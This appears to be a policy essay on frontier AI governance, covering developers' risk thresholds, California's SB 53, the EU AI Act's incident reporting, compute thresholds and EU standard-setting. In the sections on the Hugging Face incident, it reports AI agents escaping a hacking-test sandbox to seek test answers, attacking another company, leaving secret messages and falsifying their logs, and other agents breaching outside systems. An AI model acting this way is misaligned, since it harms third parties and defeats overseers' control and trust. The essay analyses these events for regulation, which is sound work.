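The competitive problem would be smaller if all developers had the same thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that the companies had produced them ad hoc and with little justification. Their cybersecurity thresholds differed as follows.

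| Framework | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a general goal |
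| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | No cybersecurity threshold |

Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

Anterola and colleagues make the two comparable by translating both into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes. They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and adjust it for how widely the developer releases the model.

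Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. If the developer sells access only to vetted customers, and this cuts the added harm by four-fifths, the model adds $25 million, though its abilities are the same. Restricting access makes no difference to whether the model counts as dangerous under a threshold like OpenAI's, but it could under one like Google DeepMind's.

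There are good arguments for basing a threshold on either capability or expected harm. Testers can check a capability more easily than they can forecast crime, and a model keeps its capabilities if someone steals it. Expected harm is closer to what people care about. But neither company has to use the same approach as its competitors, so each can claim to have a serious cybersecurity threshold while promising something different.

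Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with each company free to be stricter. They don't claim to have found the right numbers. Their cybersecurity estimates rely on illustrative assumptions, and even the starting point is uncertain. They assume global cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a minimum. They had more success with automated AI research, where they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing, which covers the wording all three companies use. So comparison is feasible in some areas, but someone would still have to decide how much extra harm is tolerable to set an agreed threshold.

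### How California made the frameworks binding

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, left most of these differences in place. It followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who based their advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on an "ethos of 'trust but verify'".

Most of the law's duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. But the law lets each company choose its own standards and methods, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed, and only requires it to follow the ones it has written down.

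The state does define the catastrophes that a framework must address, as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of victims in OpenAI's own definition. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, send it summaries of their internal risk assessments and protect whistleblowers. They can change their frameworks without permission, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

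*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the best rationale for this arrangement. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence they need. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the results, and government bodies can then check their claims. The report adds that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". On this view, developers define safety provisionally while the state learns enough to do more.

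California has so far done more to trust developers than to verify what they do. To overcome opposition to SB 53, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The Carnegie writers largely agree that the state needs to get better at evaluation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law might also create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors.

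### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

The accusation concerned what the model might do by itself, not how criminals might use it. A model that is good at hacking might get round its developer's controls, then sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's framework lists several precautions for a model with High cybersecurity capability, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it.

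OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so it did not think the requirement applied.

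The framework partly supports OpenAI. The requirement appears in a table that lists risks and safeguards in separate columns. In the risk column, OpenAI describes the danger of a model evading its controls as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", and it would be reasonable to require a safeguard only where the danger exists. But the safeguards column, which lists what OpenAI must do, contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

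Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists arguments the company could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. On the most natural reading, OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy in a formal safeguards report, so it can hardly use that lack as a reason not to write one. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the Midas Project's fits the text better.

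Even if OpenAI was right about the text, it still had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and had used proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

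OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking as a precaution, because it could not rule the capability out, but it took a lack of good evidence about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Rudner would have recognised this as a choice about which mistake is worse. The choice may have been defensible, since OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months and thought the results suggested a low risk of misalignment. But OpenAI also admitted that this monitoring reviewed activity after the fact and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

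The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not say whether it was investigating. No action against OpenAI over the release has come to light since.

### Who should decide what a self-written rule means?

OpenAI has an advantage in explaining what its framework was supposed to achieve, because its staff wrote it. Before SB 53, its explanation might have been enough. A company can clarify a voluntary promise, and anyone who dislikes the clarification can complain. Once the law requires the company to keep the promise, the public needs to be able to rely on the published words. If private intentions could override those words, a developer could excuse almost any breach as a misunderstanding.

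Other developers have interpreted their rules in ways that suited a release. According to Gallagher, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the threshold did not apply to coding models. Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". It then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run more. These accounts come from the group making the accusations, but they suggest that precise numbers don't prevent arguments about when a rule applies.

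Courts would normally settle such an argument. They often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, since the insurer chose the words and could have made them clearer. The same approach would give developers a reason to draft carefully. But courts are traditionally reluctant to punish people under unclear rules, and a developer facing a penalty could say that it had no fair warning, though this is less persuasive when the developer wrote the rule itself.

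Judges could decide whether the autonomy condition was part of OpenAI's framework, but they would need technical help to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex met it, and they would rule long after the release. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve these disputes before a model ships. Until one does, a developer that finds an ambiguity in its framework should at least amend the text before relying on the more convenient reading. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have done this, and SB 53 would have allowed it. OpenAI would have had to publish and justify the change, which is more demanding than adding a note to a system card.

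However, strict enforcement can encourage companies to avoid breaking detailed promises by leaving them out of legally binding documents. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) did something similar on 28 May, less than four months after the dispute began. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its official framework under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and may go beyond what the law requires.

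OpenAI had other reasons for writing a new framework, which also covers its obligations in Europe, and there is no evidence that the dispute prompted it. In the new framework, OpenAI still commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. But the new framework describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, and omits the requirement that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking.

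## What happens when legislators write the definitions?

Developers can drop awkward promises from their own frameworks, but they can't change definitions written into law. SB 53 leaves most safety practices to the companies, but California's legislators defined which accidents a developer must report and which models count as frontier models. In 2026, state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the year's best-known AI accident, and Anthropic revealed that most of its new models were too small to qualify as frontier models under the law.

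### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. By OpenAI's account, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

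Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, and nobody died or was injured. The company announced on 16 July that an attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own testing, then named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as being among those responsible. About 700 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that drew on a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

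### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines a critical safety incident in four parts, and an event needs to satisfy only one of them.

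| What happens | Further conditions | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission | Death or bodily injury | Nobody hurt |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The right kind of event, but far too small |
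| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, nobody hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In the second part of the definition, legislators closely anticipated the event. Their list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But under this part, a developer doesn't have to report anything until the damage reaches the scale of a disaster.

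The fourth part is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so it is the only one that could give the state a warning. It makes an exception for evaluations, but only for those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. If OpenAI had built a test to find out whether a model would lie to its monitors, lies would have been what the test was designed to elicit, and there would be little point in reporting every one. OpenAI built this test to measure hacking, so on the most natural reading the exception doesn't apply. KQED overstated the exception when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

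The agents do seem to have deceived OpenAI. They left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of METR's findings. The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and that it had removed their safeguards itself, so the episode revealed little about the models it sells. But agents that can escape, cooperate, attack a company and falsify their logs are very close to what legislators had in mind when they wrote about cyberattacks and loss of control. I'm not sure how a court would rule, but there is at least a reasonable argument that the episode had to be reported.

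On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Snow was right about the first three parts of the definition, but METR did not publish its findings, the best evidence on the fourth, until later that month. In December the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still thought it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

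A report to the state would not have informed the public directly. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. But OpenAI would have had to tell officials about the incident within 15 days, whether or not the company publicised it.

Without a clear duty to report incidents, companies have been slow to disclose them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Laws in New York and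 Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition as California's law and so have the same gap.

### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

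- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than California's definition. A single death is enough whatever the model did to cause it, and there is no minimum amount of property damage. But developers still don't have to report a near miss, only incidents that caused some harm. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance does treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

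In the *Lawfare* article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue instead that OpenAI did have to report this event, but that future incidents may not qualify. The rest of their title is "If We're Lucky", and under the wording of Article 3(49), whether an incident must be reported could depend on luck. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so if escaped agents break into a server that holds customers' data, the developer may well have to report it. It may not have to if the same agents use the same methods on a server that holds only test answers, even though the models would be equally dangerous and the developer would have lost control of them in the same way.

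OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The definition leaves room for that because many of its terms are vague or undefined, as DLA Piper notes.

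The AI Office began using its enforcement powers before lawyers had settled the definition. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office's questions to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

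Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Europe's loose wording therefore had a practical advantage, because the regulator could start asking questions even though legal experts still dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Under Snow's reading of SB 53, OpenAI owed California no report, although Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack. The disadvantage of Europe's wording is that OpenAI got to decide first which of its accidents were serious. If the Commission tries to fine a company for not reporting an incident, the company will have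 a good argument that nobody had told it which incidents it had to report.

### Ignorance or compromise?

An earlier bill suggests that California's gap didn't arise because legislators failed to understand AI. SB 1047, which they passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers a model that acts autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both phrases describe the Hugging Face incident well, although legislators wrote them about two years before it happened. Neither requires an injury, and the reporting duty has no exception for evaluations.

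Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being proved right. Under SB 1047, an incident counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that the escape revealed a danger without increasing it. Wiener is probably right, though, because a hacking model is more dangerous loose on the internet than in a sandbox. SB 53 is better drafted on this point, since the fourth part of its definition requires a model's behaviour to *demonstrate* a higher risk.

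California's legislators had broader language in 2024 but enacted narrower language in 2025. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls the bill "narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "light-touch". Wiener told KQED that the aim was a meaningful bill that the governor "would sign". This doesn't prove that anyone bargained over the definition of an incident in particular, but compromise explains the overall change much better than ignorance does.

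People did not agree that the danger was real. Eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". In his veto message, Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". OpenAI knew far more about its models than any legislator, but it opposed SB 1047, later lobbied against SB 53, and asked for a broader law only after the accident.

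The Office of Emergency Services has defended the narrower wording. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never supposed to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. That is sensible, because officials could miss the reports that mattered if developers had to report every stolen password. But it doesn't justify leaving out this incident, in which the AI model attacked another company. Legislators could require reports of that kind of event without requiring one for every phishing email.

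OpenAI has since asked for something similar. In a post on 21 August, it called for SB 53 to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The monitoring would look for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. Only two months earlier, OpenAI's proposal for a federal law had limited incident reports to deployed models. It had also warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a stronger law might hold back OpenAI's competitors, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI's motives matter less if the proposal is good, and this one would cover the stage of development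 when the accident happened.

Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on 7 December that would go further. Lost Coast Outpost reports that it would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The lower threshold has attracted more attention, but the disclosure requirement would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt in that incident, so the lower threshold alone would not have brought it under the second part of the definition.

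The underlying mistake was to use one threshold for two purposes. A company deciding which disasters to prepare for can reasonably concentrate on those that might kill more than 50 people. A state that wants early warning needs to hear about much smaller events, because it would learn of a disaster that killed 50 people without a company's report.

### Which models count?

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. On that estimate, a developer that trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses:

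6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is just under the threshold. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below the 10^26 line. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company did not leave out reinforcement learning to get a lower figure. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the line.

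This matters because SB 53 attaches some duties to companies and others to models. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. If its annual revenue is also more than $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. But the framework only has to cover its frontier models, so the company can leave out any models below the threshold. Most of the other duties are limited in the same way.

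| Duty | Model above 10^26 | Model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover the model | May leave it out |
| Transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Required | "Encouraged, but not required" |

Anthropic could therefore release a model that advances the frontier without publishing anything about it under SB 53. The last row is more troubling, because if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped and killed a hundred people, SB 53 would not require its developer to report the incident. A new company that reached the frontier without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties under the law.

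Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047, by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security". His warning seems more justified now than it did in 2024. But the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute.

Legislators had good reasons to choose compute. It is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins. But outsiders have a harder time checking it than developers do. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, so people outside Anthropic could easily have assumed that the law covered models it did not. Uuk summarises an open letter asking the EU to develop its own means of verifying what companies say about their compute.

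Alternatives to computing thresholds have problems too. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed as a basis for limits, tracks what a model can do more closely than the amount of computing used to train it. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A threshold based on loss could therefore miss some of the abilities that people worry about most. Attaching every duty to the developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would prevent individual models from being exempted because they fall below a threshold, but someone would still have to decide which developers to include.

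### How the definitions can change

California's Department of Technology must finish its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether people can tell in advance that a definition applies to them, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify it. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department would consider only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. That deadline fell weeks before the Hugging Face incident and six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

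A bigger limitation is that the statute tells the department to review only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not those of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". When critics raised the Hugging Face incident, a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of the definitions that determine whom the law covers, but the annual review leaves out the definition that failed in July.

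SB 1047 would have made the compute threshold easier to change. A state agency would have updated it each year by regulation, without another vote by legislators. A nine-member board would have had to approve the updates, and its members would have included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, as well as someone from the AI industry. But legislators had also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not have removed that condition. As training became cheaper, powerful models might have fallen outside that bill as well.

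### Principles and rules

Legislators can write principles or rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the principle that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure" with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a specified protocol. Rules make it clear what companies must do and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances, but companies can't be sure how to comply, and regulators have to spend more on enforcement. Most laws fall somewhere in between, and a single law can be precise about some things and vague about others.

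SB 53 is vague about safety practices, which each developer describes in its own framework, but precise about who must report what. The precise parts have caused the trouble described here. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the minimum of 50 casualties are easy to apply, but the threshold missed models at the frontier, and the casualty minimum helped to exclude an accident that almost everyone involved considered serious. Europe's definition of a "serious incident" is closer to a principle, which gave the AI Office more room to act and OpenAI more room to decide what to report.

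Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules as people learn more. They attach two conditions: regulators and third parties must closely monitor how developers comply, and governments must urgently build up their own expertise. Without those conditions, developers decide for themselves what the principles mean. California adopted the flexible part of this approach without much of the supervision.

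The recommendation also assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and OpenAI's rapid introduction of new monitoring after the breach supports this. It assumes too that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so somebody has to supervise them. Finally, Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The AI Office's experience so far fits this last assumption, since it could tell that the companies' disclosures were insufficient without first specifying exactly what they should contain. But this is only one case, and the Office has not yet had to defend a penalty.

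Incident reporting may need less flexibility than other duties, because an unnecessary report takes up only some staff time at the company and the regulator, while a missing report could leave other developers running the same kind of test with the same weakness. Legislators could therefore write a plain rule for the cases they already know about, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and add a general duty to report anything else that shows a serious loss of control. They could use a much narrower definition for penalties, because a company deserves clear warning of what it must not do.

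Even a well-drafted principle needs someone to supply the detail. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice of who does this as separate from how specific the law should be. Legislators can give the job to a regulator or a standards body, or leave it to the developer, and whoever gets it will write much of the definition.

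## Who writes the technical standards that laws rely on?

Europe's AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but legislators left a private committee to work out much of what a company has to do to meet them. The committee has taken much longer than planned, and companies have been supplying the missing detail themselves. Companies also hold many of the seats on the committee.

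### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The European Union has regulated products this way since 1985. In February 2026 the European Commission described the process for AI to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six steps:

1. The AI Act imposes a general duty, for example that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system.
2. The Commission sends a formal request to a standards body. In 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to cover the duties on high-risk AI. It amended the request in 2025.
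3. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, but they don't draft or vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC invite public comments on the finished draft, and their national members then vote on it.
5. The Commission assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
6. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities presume it complies with the duties the standard covers.

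A standard that has gone through this process is called a harmonised standard. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then have to prove that their way is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

The Commission can reject a draft, but it says it cannot interfere with the technical content as long as the text fits the law. Member states and the European Parliament can object once a standard appears in the Official Journal, and the Commission then decides whether to keep it. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the committee's work falls short, though in February it had no plans to do so. The committee therefore makes most of the choices, and the role of public bodies is mainly to accept or block them.

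### What the legislators left open

Those choices can be large. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Just Security points out that the most accurate system may be one that people can't effectively oversee, and that the Act leaves this problem to the standards.

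Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits agency is choosing between two systems for deciding claims. The first applies a short list of rules that a caseworker can follow and gets 6% of cases wrong. The second is a neural network that gets 4% wrong but gives no reasons. If caseworkers catch half of the first system's mistakes and a tenth of the second's, the final error rates are 3% and 3.6%, so the less accurate system leads to better decisions. If they catch only a quarter of the first system's mistakes, its final error rate is 4.5% and the neural network does better.

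Researchers can measure how many mistakes caseworkers catch, but the committee first has to decide whether "accuracy" refers to the software alone or to the software and the caseworker together. It also has to decide whether claimants should get a decision that somebody can explain, even if that means more mistakes overall. Expertise in neural networks doesn't help with that second question.

Article 9 of the Act is just as open-ended. It requires the risks that remain after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but legislators didn't say how much risk that allows. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) said that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions such requirements raise.

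A committee can avoid those questions by standardising a procedure instead of a result. For example, it might list the steps for finding bias in a dataset without saying how much bias is too much. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to work this way and that it makes a result harder to enforce. The group, which studies corporate lobbying, reported his comments in *Bias baked in* (2025). In the same investigation, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step and still sell a harmful system.

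The Commission's checklist for assessing standards may make this worse. According to the checklist, requirements should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, but the committee should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how anyone could write a precise standard for "acceptable" risk without interpreting the word.

### The delay

The duties on high-risk systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, a year after the deadline for the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC then missed the August 2025 deadline, and the Commission urged them to deal with the delay.

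Legislators eventually delayed the law's duties because the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date.

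A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted the start of the duties to depend on whether the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Fixed dates are better, because under the Commission's plan anyone on the committee who disliked the law could have postponed it by drafting slowly. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees already suspected large technology companies of causing delays on purpose, though the group published no proof. Companies may still hope for another postponement, now that legislators have granted one.

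The first harmonised standard for the AI Act appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the Commission's first request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October the citation of EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, or how a company organises and checks its own work. A company that sells hiring software can now look up what procedures it should have, but it still needs another standard for how accurate the software should be.

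### What companies write in the meantime

Just Security warns that until the other standards appear, a company's own description of how it complies may end up as the standard. The article's example is a government agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud when no standard limits how many innocent people it may flag. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 900 of them along with 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, which is 4,950 people. The company that built the system could truthfully say that it classified about 95% of all claims correctly, even though about 85% of the people it flagged are innocent. If the company documents only the 95% figure, it has decided that the legal duty of accuracy applies to claims overall rather than to the people flagged.

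The Dutch tax administration also used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Parents from immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. Just Security blames the lack of a published limit on errors, saying that such a limit could have forced the administration to correct the system earlier. That is plausible, but a limit would have helped only if someone had checked the results against it.

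A company that writes its own standard risks having a court later reject it. But the people affected bear more of the harm, and they may never learn that the company wrote the standard a court used to judge their case.

Just Security proposes a good test for any rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something the company didn't choose itself. A harmonised standard that only listed procedures could also fail this test, because the company would still choose what result to aim for.

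### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people connected to the committee and found 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

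Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete, but sees no reason to think that some members are more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants have more reason to mention it than civil servants do, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants mostly don't.

The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that more than 200 experts had registered. It accepted that most participants came from industry and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later, it cited to the Ombudsman a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

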